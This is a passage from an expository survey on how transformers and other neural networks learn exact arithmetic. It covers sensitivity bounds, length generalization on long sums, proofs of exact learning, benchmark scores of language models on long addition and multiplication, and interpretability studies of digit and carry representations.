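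Average sensitivity does separate addition from PARITY. The first digit of a sum depends on a distant column only if the digits in every column between them add up to 9. For random digits, each column does so with probability 1/10. The expected number of columns to the right that can affect the first digit is therefore less than

$$1+\frac1{10}+\frac1{100}+\dots=\frac{10}{9}.$$

In PARITY, changing any one of the n bits changes the answer, whatever the string. When two numbers are added, the first digit of the sum depends on average on about one column besides the first, although in 4999 + 0000 raising any of the last three zeros changes the first digit. If Hahn and Rofin's second theorem carries over from bits to digits, it gives no reason to think that addition needs exact weights.

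The difficult cases are also rare. When two random 20-digit numbers are added, the probability that the last column can affect the first digit is only 10⁻¹⁸. A transformer could ignore all distant columns and still have a tiny average error, even though its uniform error over all pairs would be large.

### Three ways around the bounds

One remedy is to multiply the attention scores by log n, as Chiang and Cholak propose. If one token's original score exceeds all the others by g, its weight becomes

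$$\frac{n^{g}}{n^{g}+n-1}.$$

For n = 1,000 and g = 2, the weight is 0.999, compared with 0.007 without the scaling. It tends to 1 for every g above 1, so a head can attend to one token at any input length. The scaled scores are unbounded as n grows, so the continuity theorem does not apply to these transformers. When Pasten and colleagues used this scaling in language models, changes to the row of zeros affected the next token much more often.

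Scaling by log n does not solve PARITY, where the network must combine all the bits rather than find one. Hahn and Rofin's theorem still applies when the scaling is in the first layer. Scaling does not settle addition either, because a head that looks for the nearest column whose digits do not add up to 9 may have many candidates and must score nearer ones higher. If n scores lie between fixed limits m and M, some neighboring scores differ by at most (M − m)/(n − 1). This difference tends to zero even after multiplication by log n, so the head cannot always clearly favor the right column.

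Layer normalization with ε = 0 is more powerful because it rescales any nonzero difference to a fixed size, but it also introduces a discontinuity inside the network. An error in the weights that pushes a tiny score across zero reverses the answer, and for PARITY the scores get closer to zero as the strings get longer.

The third remedy is to have the model write intermediate results, as in the group experiments of He and colleagues. For PARITY, the model writes the running result after each bit, so each written token depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded as n grows, for PARITY and any other finite-state machine. They trained a transformer to write these steps and found that noise in its weights did little damage even at lengths of about 300. In right-to-left addition, each step depends on two digits and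 a carry.

The number of written steps must grow with the input, because a fixed number is equivalent to a fixed number of extra layers, which Pasten and colleagues' theorem still covers. When the number grows, the theorem no longer covers the whole computation, but each step still has to find its next bit in an ever longer prompt. Changing that bit alone changes the correct next token, so with bounded scores the margin of each step must also eventually shrink. Written steps turn a problem like PARITY into many problems like FIRST, which transformers handle well at practical lengths and can handle at all lengths with scaling by log n.

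### When one transformer works for every length

For some functions, no remedy is necessary. *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2024) proves a universal approximation theorem for functions that depend on one chosen token x and on the distribution of tokens in the input, which records what share of the tokens has each value but not how many there are. If the function is continuous in both, then for every ε > 0 there is a single transformer, usable with any number of tokens, whose error is at most ε for all distributions and all x.

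This reverses the order of choice in Yun and colleagues' theorem. The transformer depends on the target and ε, but the input length can be chosen afterwards and may even be infinite. The number of heads and the size of the token vectors do not depend on ε. The theorem sets no limit on the number of layers or the size of the feedforward networks.

For the purposes of continuity, two distributions are close if every continuous function has nearly the same average under both. Changing one token out of n changes any such average by order 1/n, so the new distribution is close to the original when n is large.

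With this notion, the distributions on a compact set of tokens also form a compact set. For example, the share of ones determines the distribution of a bit string, so strings of all lengths become points in the closed interval from 0 to 1. A longer string does not take the input outside this interval, as a larger magnitude would, or add coordinates, as it did in the classical theorems.

Furuya and colleagues then use the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which covers approximation on compact sets by sums of products of simple functions. The theorem requires that these functions include a constant and that, for any two different inputs, at least one of the functions gives different outputs. Here the simple functions are single attention heads applied to weighted sums of each token's coordinates. Finally, they replace the products with feedforward networks, which can approximate multiplication because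 all the values are bounded.

The theorem covers MEAN because it is a continuous function of the share of ones. MAJORITY also depends only on this share, but it jumps at one half. For 1,001 bits, MAJORITY is 0 at a share of 500/1,001 and 1 at 501/1,001, and this gap narrows as strings get longer. Any continuous function of the share therefore has a uniform error of at least one half on MAJORITY across all string lengths.

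The share of ones in a string does not determine its PARITY. The strings 10 and 1010 are both half ones, but 10 has an odd number of ones and 1010 has an even number. Also supplying 1/n, where n is the string's length, distinguishes these two strings but does not help in general. As n grows, 1/n tends to 0 and the shares k/n and (k + 1)/n approach each other, but strings with k and k + 1 ones still have different parities.

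Addition depends on the order of the digits, so each token must include its position, for example as a fraction of the total length. The distribution of tokens then determines where each digit is. But the prompts 499…9+0…01= and 499…9+0…00= differ in only one token, so their distributions become arbitrarily close as the numbers get longer. The first digits of the sums remain 5 and 4, so the target is not a continuous function of the distribution.

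Furuya and colleagues also prove a version for causal attention, which needs stronger conditions. Each token has a time between 0 and 1, and attention at each position covers only the tokens up to its own time. Without further limits, the contexts at different positions do not form a compact set. The theorem therefore requires that the distribution of tokens change with time at no more than a fixed rate and that a fixed share of the context be at time 0. If n digits have evenly spaced times, neighboring digits can differ completely within a time of 1/n, so the rate of change can grow with n. If only the first token is at time 0, its share of the context shrinks to 1/n. Long numbers in this form therefore fail the conditions, whether or not the task involves carries.

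A transformer can also turn one collection of tokens into another. *Continuous transformations of probability measures and their transport representations* (Lavenant and Savaré, 2026) shows when the theorem extends to this case. The transformation must give equal tokens equal outputs, because a transformer always does. If it also has a finite Lipschitz constant, a single deep transformer can approximate it for collections of every size.

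The weak influence of single tokens can be an advantage. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) construct transformers whose output provably changes at a limited rate with the context, whatever its length, to protect them against small malicious changes in the input. They prove that these transformers can approximate every target with matching Lipschitz limits. Changing one of n tokens then changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. This is desirable when a single token should not decide the answer, but it rules out PARITY, where flipping any one bit changes the answer.

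## Small transformers trained on short sums and tested on longer ones

Some networks can add exactly, but a network has to be trained to do so from examples, and every training set has a longest example. Length generalization means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. Testing a network on longer sums shows whether it has learned a method of addition that works for all numbers or only for those of the training lengths.

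*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments by Nogueira and others, who trained language models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters on 15-digit sums in 2021. None of the models could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits allowed some success at 60, but beyond a certain amount of data, more examples made little difference.

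### Writing the units first and lining up the columns

In 2023, Nayoung Lee and others showed that small transformers learn addition better and from fewer examples when all numbers are written in reverse, units digit first. Most later experiments use this format.

Reversing the digits removes the long carry chains. When the model writes a digit, its input already includes the previous digit of the answer, which reveals the carry. Suppose the previous column has digits a and b, and the model wrote o below them. Without a carry out of that column, o is a + b or a + b + 1. With a carry, o is 10 lower, so there is a carry exactly when o < a + b. In 58 + 67, the units add up to 15 and the model writes 5, which is less than 15, so the tens column receives a carry. Each new digit therefore depends on at most five others, two in its own column and three in the one before.

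The model still has to find those five digits. In the reversed string 85+76=521, matching digits are three places apart, and this distance grows with the length of the numbers. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding the matching digits is a greater obstacle than the addition itself. In its experiments, standard transformers had trouble even with reversed digits and millions of examples. An earlier remedy put a letter before each digit, as in a6b7c5+a1b6c3=a7b3c9 for 576 + 361 = 937. This doubles the length of the answer, and the results varied widely between training runs. Some models were nearly perfect at 100 digits, while others got every 90-digit sum wrong.

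McLeish and colleagues instead add a learned vector, called an Abacus embedding, to each digit to mark its place within its own number. The units digits of both numbers and of the answer share one vector, the tens digits share another, and so on. Since the training numbers have at most 20 digits, the vectors for higher places would normally stay untrained. To prevent this, they start the count at a random place between 1 and 100 during training, so a 20-digit number can occupy places 100 to 119. In tests, the count always starts at 1.

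Transformers with 16 layers and Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums longer than those in training, with up to 100 digits per number. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues also fed the input into every layer and reused the same layers, much as the exact right-to-left adder reuses one layer for every column. The models could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length, while the best earlier result was 2.5 times the training length. Abacus embeddings cannot work at digit positions that never occurred in training, so adding longer numbers requires training with a wider range of starting positions.

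Position coupling, which Hanseul Cho and others proposed in the same year, also gives matching digits the same position. *Differentiable Exact Learning* states that such transformer methods work up to two to seven times the training length, and that accuracy falls quickly beyond that.

### Learning from related tasks and from the model's own answers

A transformer can also add longer numbers without special position labels if it is trained on related tasks at the greater length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits. This training alone gave little accuracy beyond 16 digits. When they mixed in two tasks with up to 32 digits, adding each column without carries and marking where the carries occur, some of the models could add numbers with up to about 32 digits. Mixing in reversed subtraction with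 32 digits had a similar effect.

Copying the first of two 32-digit numbers did not help, so exposure to longer strings is not enough. Both of the helpful column tasks require the model to match digits from two numbers, which copying does not. Even with the same data, transfer succeeded from some random starting weights and failed from others, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated during training. Transfer was strongest when the related tasks were between half and twice as long as the sums.

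Training on ordinary text can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took versions of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, from different stages of its training on text and code, and trained each on reversed addition. Versions from later stages generalized to longer sums, although the model could do almost no reversed addition before it was trained on the task.

Another method lets the model produce its own longer examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) started by training a transformer with 14 million parameters and no position encoding on two million correct reversed sums of 1 to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, then trained on its uncorrected answers together with the older data. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits.

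In each round, the model has to generalize by only one digit, and its answers become training data for the next round, so it never has to jump from 16 digits to 100. This works for addition because nearly all the answers are right. In multiplication, wrong answers accumulated over successive rounds until training failed, so Lee and colleagues had to filter the answers by length and by majority vote.

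### Random sums contain few long carries

A high score on random 100-digit sums does not show that a model handles long carries, because random sums rarely contain any. A column creates a carry with probability 0.45 and passes one on with probability 1/10. A carry could start in any of 95 columns and still pass through at least five more, so the expected number of these carries per sum is about 95 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0004. Fewer than one random sum in 2,000 contains one.

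According to *Differentiable Exact Learning*, the Neural GPU, a network from 2015, seemed to have learned addition because it could add random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in its training. In later tests, it failed on sums with long carries and on symmetric inputs.

### Repeating a learned rule

Two projects in 2026 reached far greater lengths without a transformer. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all follow the same rule. A small network computes each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbors' states. After every step, the system replaces each computed state with the nearest allowed symbol, and it stops when no cell changes.

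This system has 99 parameters and was trained for 24 seconds on 16-bit numbers. It then added numbers of up to a million bits without error. The tests included random sums and sums of the form 111…1 + 1, in which the carry crosses every column. For a million bits, the random sum took 22 steps and the sum with the long carry took 1,000,001.

The design explains much of this result. Two bits and an incoming carry have only eight combinations, all of which occur in short numbers. Wei also trains the network on single updates, using the correct next state as the target. If the learned rule is right in every case, rounding after each step keeps the sum exact at any length, as in the right-to-left adder. Wei blames the failures of transformers on their parallel processing, arguing that a carry must travel step by step. But look-ahead finds all carries in a fixed number of layers, so parallel processing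 alone does not prevent addition.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* goes beyond single columns and trains a network to carry out a whole written procedure. The network controls a marker that moves over a grid of symbols, much as a pupil works on squared paper. At each step it reads a symbol x, updates its memory vector h, writes a symbol and moves to a neighboring cell:

$$h_{\text{new}}=A_xh,\qquad \text{symbol}=\arg\max(B_xh),\qquad \text{move}=\arg\max(C_xh).$$

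Each symbol has its own set of trained matrices A, B and C, and "arg max" selects the option with the highest score. Because the grid can grow, the network does not have to store the numbers in its memory.

Each training example is a complete record of what an expert program reads, writes and does next, without the program's internal states. For decimal addition, 250 records with numbers of at most three digits were enough, while decimal multiplication took 10,000 records with numbers of at most five digits. Several trained networks then made no mistakes up to the test limits of 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, although success depended on how the learning rate changed during training. Adding two numbers that each consist of 5,000 nines takes 50,070,010 steps because the marker moves back and forth between them.

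At each length, the tests used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. In the repeated-digit sums, either every column creates its own carry, as in 777…7 + 555…5, or none does, as in 444…4 + 555…5. So in these sums a carry never passes through a row of columns that each add up to 9.

| Source | Longest sums in training | Result on longer sums | What the method builds in |
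|---|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 99.1% on average, up to 100 digits | units first, column labels, repeated layers |
| Cai and colleagues | 16 digits, related tasks up to 32 | success up to about 32 digits in some runs | units first, practice on parts of the task |
| Lee and colleagues | 16 digits with correct answers, then the model's own | nearly perfect up to 100 digits | units first, one more digit per round |
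| Wei | 16 bits | 100% up to 1,000,000 bits | one rule for all columns, rounding after each step |
| *Differentiable Exact Learning* | 3 digits | no errors in tests up to 5,000 digits | a full record of the procedure, one rule for all steps |

### Proofs of exact learning

No finite set of tests covers all whole numbers, so *Differentiable Exact Learning* also provides proofs. A trained network can be reduced to a finite table of rules, which is simple enough to prove correct, by running the network on many inputs and grouping memory vectors that lie close together. Each group becomes one state in the table. If the rules contradict each other, the grouping is repeated with a smaller maximum distance between vectors in a group.

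The proofs show that the extracted tables follow the expert's procedure for addition and multiplication on numbers of every length, in both binary and decimal. Long carries are therefore no longer a gap for these tables. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. Applying the proofs to the network itself also requires assuming that no input ever leads its memory outside the table, which the experiments support but do not prove.

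In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove a result about training ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose width tends to infinity. In this limit, a formula gives the probability distribution of the trained network's outputs over random starting weights.

The networks learn rules for single columns instead of whole sums. Binary addition needs four rules per column:

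- If only the first bit is 1, write 1.
- If only the second bit is 1, write 1.
- If both bits are 1, set the carry.
- If the carry is set, put a 1 in the next column.

Applying these rules repeatedly adds two ℓ-bit numbers in at most 2ℓ passes, much like the binary adder that alternates between partial sums and shifted carries. Training uses one example per rule, so ten-bit addition takes 40 examples, although there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible pairs. Multiplication takes 21 examples per bit, or 210 for ten-bit numbers.

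Each training example contains one rule's pattern, but an input during addition can contain many patterns at once. To limit interference, Back de Luca and colleagues encode the patterns as vectors at right angles to each other. For an output bit that should be 1, the average output of the trained networks is then

$$w_1+m\,w_0.$$

The positive weight w₁ comes from the rule that applies. Each of the m other rules that would also set this bit contributes w₀, which is zero or negative. In addition, m is at most 1 and w₁ is at least four times the size of w₀, so the result is positive. For a bit that should be 0, the average output is not positive, so its sign gives the answer. (The printed theorem reverses the two signs, but its proof has them right.)

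A single trained network can differ from this average. The proof therefore averages the outputs of many independently trained networks and rounds after every pass. The number of networks needed to get exact results on all inputs with high probability grows in proportion to ℓ².

The training examples present each rule separately, whereas ordinary sums show only the rules' combined effect. The networks also have a fixed number of inputs, so longer numbers require training a new network. The theorem shows that a network can learn exactly from a tiny share of the possible inputs at one length, but not that it can generalize to other lengths.

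### Why short examples may not settle the answer

A network can be right on every short input and still have learned the wrong method. *Differentiable Exact Learning* constructs a false procedure for binary addition that matches the expert procedure at every step on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, while the expert needs 11. Both procedures would fit a training set of every possible short sum equally well. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent the false procedure, yet most of them learned one that kept working up to the test limit. Why gradient descent favors the right procedure is still an open question.

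A test length is safe for two procedures on a grid if their agreement up to that length guarantees that they agree everywhere. No algorithm can calculate a safe length for every pair of such procedures, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can do that for all programs.

A safe length exists for finite-state machines, which read a string once and have a fixed number of states. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) prove that if two such machines with at most c states agree on all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols, they agree on all strings. A machine that reads two numbers column by column, units first, and reports the final carry needs two states. By the same argument, sums with up to two columns distinguish it from every other machine with at most two states.

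A larger machine, with about 2N states, could also count the columns, report the carry correctly up to column N and always answer "no carry" after that. Both machines fit all sums with up to N columns, so a learner cannot choose between them from the examples alone. It must also prefer the smaller machine. Chen and colleagues assume an idealized learner that always picks the simplest description that fits the data.

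### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers compute, which is needed to apply this reasoning to them. At each position in a string, a program can count how many positions so far, including the current one, meet some condition. It can add and subtract such counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

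A program for MAJORITY, for instance, compares the number of ones with the number of zeros once. A longer example from Yang and colleagues checks whether brackets match and are nested at most four deep. At every position, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets must be between 0 and 4, and at the end it must be 0. The program needs two layers of counting because it must count the brackets and then check that no position breaks the rule.

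Attention can do this kind of counting because a head that weights all positions equally can compute the fraction of them that meet a condition. C-RASP programs can recognize the same sets of strings as transformers that round their values to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. Huang and others proved in 2025 that an idealized learner eventually generalizes to all lengths on tasks that C-RASP can express, but they did not determine how long the training examples must be.

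Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even with only two layers. The proof turns equations into programs. Although C-RASP can only add and compare counts, it can check a multiplication that is spelled out in the string. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is

$$xxx\;\;zzz\,y\;\;\bar z\bar z\bar z\,\bar y\;\;zzz\,y\;\;\bar z\bar z\bar z\,\bar y.$$

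It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The symbols with bars let the program check that every block has the same length. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of z̄'s must equal the number of x's, and at each ȳ this difference must be 0.

Any equation made of whole numbers, sums and products can be broken into such steps. The resulting program accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it has none. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a safe length for programs of a given size. One could then compare this program with a program that always rejects, on all strings up to that length, and find out whether the equation has a solution. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can determine whether a solution exists for every such equation, which settled a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900.

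The equation x² = 61y² + 1 shows that short strings can be misleading. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, and a string that encodes it needs at least x² symbols, or about 3 × 10¹⁸. On all shorter strings, a program that recognizes solutions to this equation gives the same answers as one that always rejects.

The theorem concerns the hardest programs of each size. It rules out a general formula for how long the training examples must be, but it does not imply that a simple task such as addition needs enormously long ones.

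### Bounds for restricted transformers

A bound does exist if the transformer also rounds inside attention, as it does on any real computer, because it can then count only up to some limit. Yang and colleagues prove that examples whose length is exponential in the transformer's size are always enough and sometimes necessary. For instance, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can test whether a string contains at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a. With p = 20, it rejects every string of fewer than 1,048,576 symbols, so examples below that length cannot distinguish it from a transformer that always rejects.

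| What the learner must identify | Sufficient length of examples |
|---|---|
| Finite-state machine with c states | 2c − 2 |
| C-RASP program with one layer and constants up to T | on the order of T² |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP program with K heads | T to a power proportional to K |
| Any C-RASP program with two or more layers | no computable bound |
| Transformer that also rounds inside attention | exponential in its size |

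The bounds in the first three rows are from Chen and colleagues. Their two-layer programs cannot compare a difference of counts with a constant such as 4, so they cannot express the bracket example.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask for approximate agreement instead. They study transformers with one or two layers that scale some or all attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. For any long string, they construct a shorter one on which the trained transformer and the correct one each give almost the same output as on the long string. If the two transformers agree on all short strings, they must therefore nearly agree on the long one.

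For one layer, a sufficient length is on the order of

$$\max\!\left(2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{L^2\Delta^7S^6\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here p is the number of bits, ε the allowed error, L a measure of the size of the weights and S the number of different tokens. The position information repeats after Δ places, and τ is the distance over which relative position matters. γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and the next. At length N, every lower-scoring token has at most N^(−γ) times the weight of a top-scoring token. Once N reaches 2^(p/γ), this ratio is at most 2⁻ᵖ and rounds to 0, so only the top-scoring tokens receive any weight. With eight bits, this happens at length 256 for γ = 1 and at 65,536 for γ = 1/2.

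Halving the allowed error quadruples the other term. If training controls only the average error, the guarantee is weaker. An average error of ε on short strings then guarantees only an error on the order of √ε on long ones, provided the tokens in both follow similar distributions. Izzo and colleagues tested their predictions on tasks such as averaging every p-th token, but not on addition. The error on long strings leveled off instead of growing, and the level was lower after training on longer strings.

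In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) consider the number of examples as well as their length. They assume that the transformer rounds every value and has no position encoding, which makes it behave like a finite-state machine that can never return to a state it has left. To compare two transformers, they build a machine of this kind that detects any difference between their outputs. If that machine can change state at most C times, two transformers that agree on all strings of up to C symbols will agree on strings of every length.

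Random examples should be longer than this minimum. With s symbols, each symbol in the string moves the machine forward with probability at least 1/s. A random string of length C may therefore complete the chain with probability only 1/s^C, but at length sC the probability is at least 1/2. For s = 2 and C = 10, doubling the length from 10 to 20 raises the guaranteed probability from about 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 2. The bound on the number of examples needed falls by the same factor. Longer training strings also reduced the number of examples needed in experiments on tasks such as checking whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred.

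The machine that tracks carries does not fit this description, because it can switch between "carry" and "no carry" any number of times. Henry and colleagues extend their results to transformers in which some attention heads read only a fixed window of the most recent tokens. If each digit of the answer came right after the two digits above it, the five digits that determine the next answer digit would always lie within such a window. In the usual format, matching digits move farther apart as the numbers get longer, so no fixed window is wide enough for every length.

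## How large language models add and multiply

A large language model learns most of its arithmetic from ordinary text rather than from arithmetic exercises. It can answer a problem immediately, after writing out steps, or by calling a calculator or program. Accuracy differs greatly between these methods, and scores from 2025 are out of date for the leading models.

### Answering at once

In late 2025, the leading models still multiplied badly without written reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counts an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right. With minimal reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.6% on addition and 14.2% on multiplication. Maximal reasoning raised these scores to 98.4% and 97.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less on multiplication, from 20.6% to 42.2%.

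In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately models of the same generation add numbers of different lengths. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for "just the answer". The accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 fell far below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most of the models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits.

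By September 2026, short sums were no longer a useful test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on a set of arithmetic questions without writing any reasoning. But each answer is a single token, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models handle long numbers.

### Writing out the steps

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on October 31, 2026, most with their reasoning set high. Each model could use up to 32,768 tokens for its reasoning and answer. The table shows the eight strongest models' exact answers out of 20 at the harder lengths. The last column also includes shorter problems.

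| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 10-digit products | 15-digit products | 20-digit products | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 168 |
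| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 149 |

In many of these failures, the model ran out of tokens rather than miscalculating. This happened to Gemini 4 Argon on 8 of the 11 long sums it missed, and to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 17 of 18. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made errors, they gave complete answers that looked like the correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

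Six months earlier, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had found that every model it tested failed on 15-digit products. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits, and reports that accuracy was often close to zero once this measure passed 100. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Two random 20-digit numbers score about 1,400, but four models in the table got all 20 of those products right.

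An informal test shows that the grading can be at fault too. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) asked models to multiply numbers of up to nine digits. In May 2025, no model got the hardest product right, and in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got it right every time. But the 2025 test compared the answers with a value that JavaScript had rounded, so it could have marked a correct answer wrong. JavaScript's ordinary numbers are 64-bit floats, which are 16 apart at this size and cannot represent the exact product, 121,932,631,112,635,269.

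### Calling a calculator or code

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It usually wrote a short Python program, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers grew. It still made errors when it did not use the program or copied the result incorrectly.

A model with an exact calculator still has to call it when necessary, send it the right calculation and copy the answer. Mohsenvand trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to call an exact arithmetic system during a conversation. On new phrasings, the trained model called the system in 98.9% of the cases that needed it, compared with 80.9% for the original model with four examples in its prompt. The trained model wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of word problems. The remaining errors come from misinterpreting the question, which a calculator cannot correct.

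### Digits on a circle

A model working without a calculator receives a number as tokens, not as a magnitude. It looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training. The vocabulary is finite, so every function of the tokens is continuous, like every function on the integers. Training also determines where the vectors lie. Two digits on either side of a jump in the function can have vectors that are far apart, and the vectors for 9 and 0 can be close together.

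One such arrangement places the digit n on a circle at an angle of 36n degrees, so that adding digits means adding angles. For 7 + 5, the angles 252° and 180° add to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the angle of the digit 2. On the number line, the remainder on division by ten drops from 9 to 0, but on the circle this is a 36° step like any other. Cosine units use the same idea for the odd-even function, but in this arrangement the waves are in the learned vectors, and the activation can be an ordinary one.

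The network still has to combine two angles, which it can do with the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The factors all lie between −1 and 1, and there are only 100 pairs of digits. The product of the factors is therefore a continuous function on a compact set, which the universal approximation theorem covers.

In a 2024 study described in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), Zhou and others found such waves in several language models, including GPT-2-XL. Feedforward layers used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and attention layers used fast waves to find remainders.

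A circle alone loses the carry, because 2 and 12 share a position on it. A helix solves this by adding a height that increases with the number. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix and construct the helix for a + b from those for a and b. According to Bolton and colleagues, the helix plays a causal role in addition.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a related shape in a small transformer that had learned to multiply. The model's final layer places the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on a parallel one. The position on the pentagon gives the remainder on division by 5, and the choice of pentagon gives the parity. Together they determine the digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2.

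### A rough sum and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is about 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers tested this account by suppressing groups of internal features and tracking the effect on the output.

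Splitting the task this way makes the estimate much easier. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate's error only has to be below 5, rather than below 1/2 as in ordinary rounding. The last digit needs no estimate because it depends only on the last digits of the two inputs, which have 100 possible pairs.

Yaniv Nikankin and others offer a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic using a collection of partial rules. One rule might respond to sums in a certain range and another to sums with a certain remainder. Bie and colleagues summarize the finding as several independent mechanisms that are each flawed but together promote the correct answer. Nikankin's study mainly covers Llama models that produce an answer of up to three digits as a single token.

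The two accounts are partly compatible, since a rough estimate and a last-digit table are also partial rules. Their predictions differ for unusual inputs, because a rotation treats all digits alike, while a collection of rules can fail where too few apply.

### The carry as a continuous quantity

For longer numbers, the model must also find the carry into each digit before it has written the digits to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a model with one token per digit, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a "carry potential" for each column from the sums r₁, r₂, … of the columns to its right:

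$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots$$

The carry into the column is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 plus the carry of 1, which is 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model computes Φ with some noise and then rounds it down. If so, errors should be most common when Φ is near a whole number and rarest when it is halfway between two. The measured rates of off-by-one errors followed this pattern, and the best fit was noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Noise of this size almost never changes the carry when Φ is 0.5, but it produces a false carry about 2% of the time when Φ is 0.9 and about 42% of the time when Φ is 0.99.

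They also changed the carry directly. In the final layer, one direction leads from the states for "4 with a carry of 1" to those for "5 with a carry of 2". Shifting a state by about 0.5 along this direction changed a correct 4 to a 5, and shifting it equally far the other way changed a correct 5 to a 4. For states that had led to errors, a shift of only 0.1 to 0.3 changed the digit, so these states lay closer to the boundary.

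The carry is also the weakest part of the calculation. Wen and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's final layer, then recomputed doubtful digits from these two values. With both values from the model, 86.7% of the digits were right. Replacing only the carry with its true value raised this to 96.0%, while replacing only the column sum raised it to 90.5%.

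When the carry is stored this way, the gap shrinks as columns are added, as it does with scaled inputs. With m columns to the right, Φ can be as close as 10⁻ᵐ to the next whole number. The tokens remove the jump at the input, but a network can recreate it by combining many digits into one continuous quantity.

Another experiment located where in the network the digit is determined. Mohsenvand added to a view's internal state the average difference between the states for two answers. Adding this difference after layer 20 of 24 changed the output to the chosen answer in 79 of 80 addition steps and all 80 multiplication steps. Adding it at layers up to 15 had no effect. This network was specially trained on single steps of written arithmetic, so the location may differ in other models.

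### Are large errors rare and close to carries?

Yuan and colleagues predict that transformers will give many exact answers and a few catastrophically wrong ones at boundaries such as carries. The measurements support parts of this prediction, but errors near carries were distinct from very large errors.

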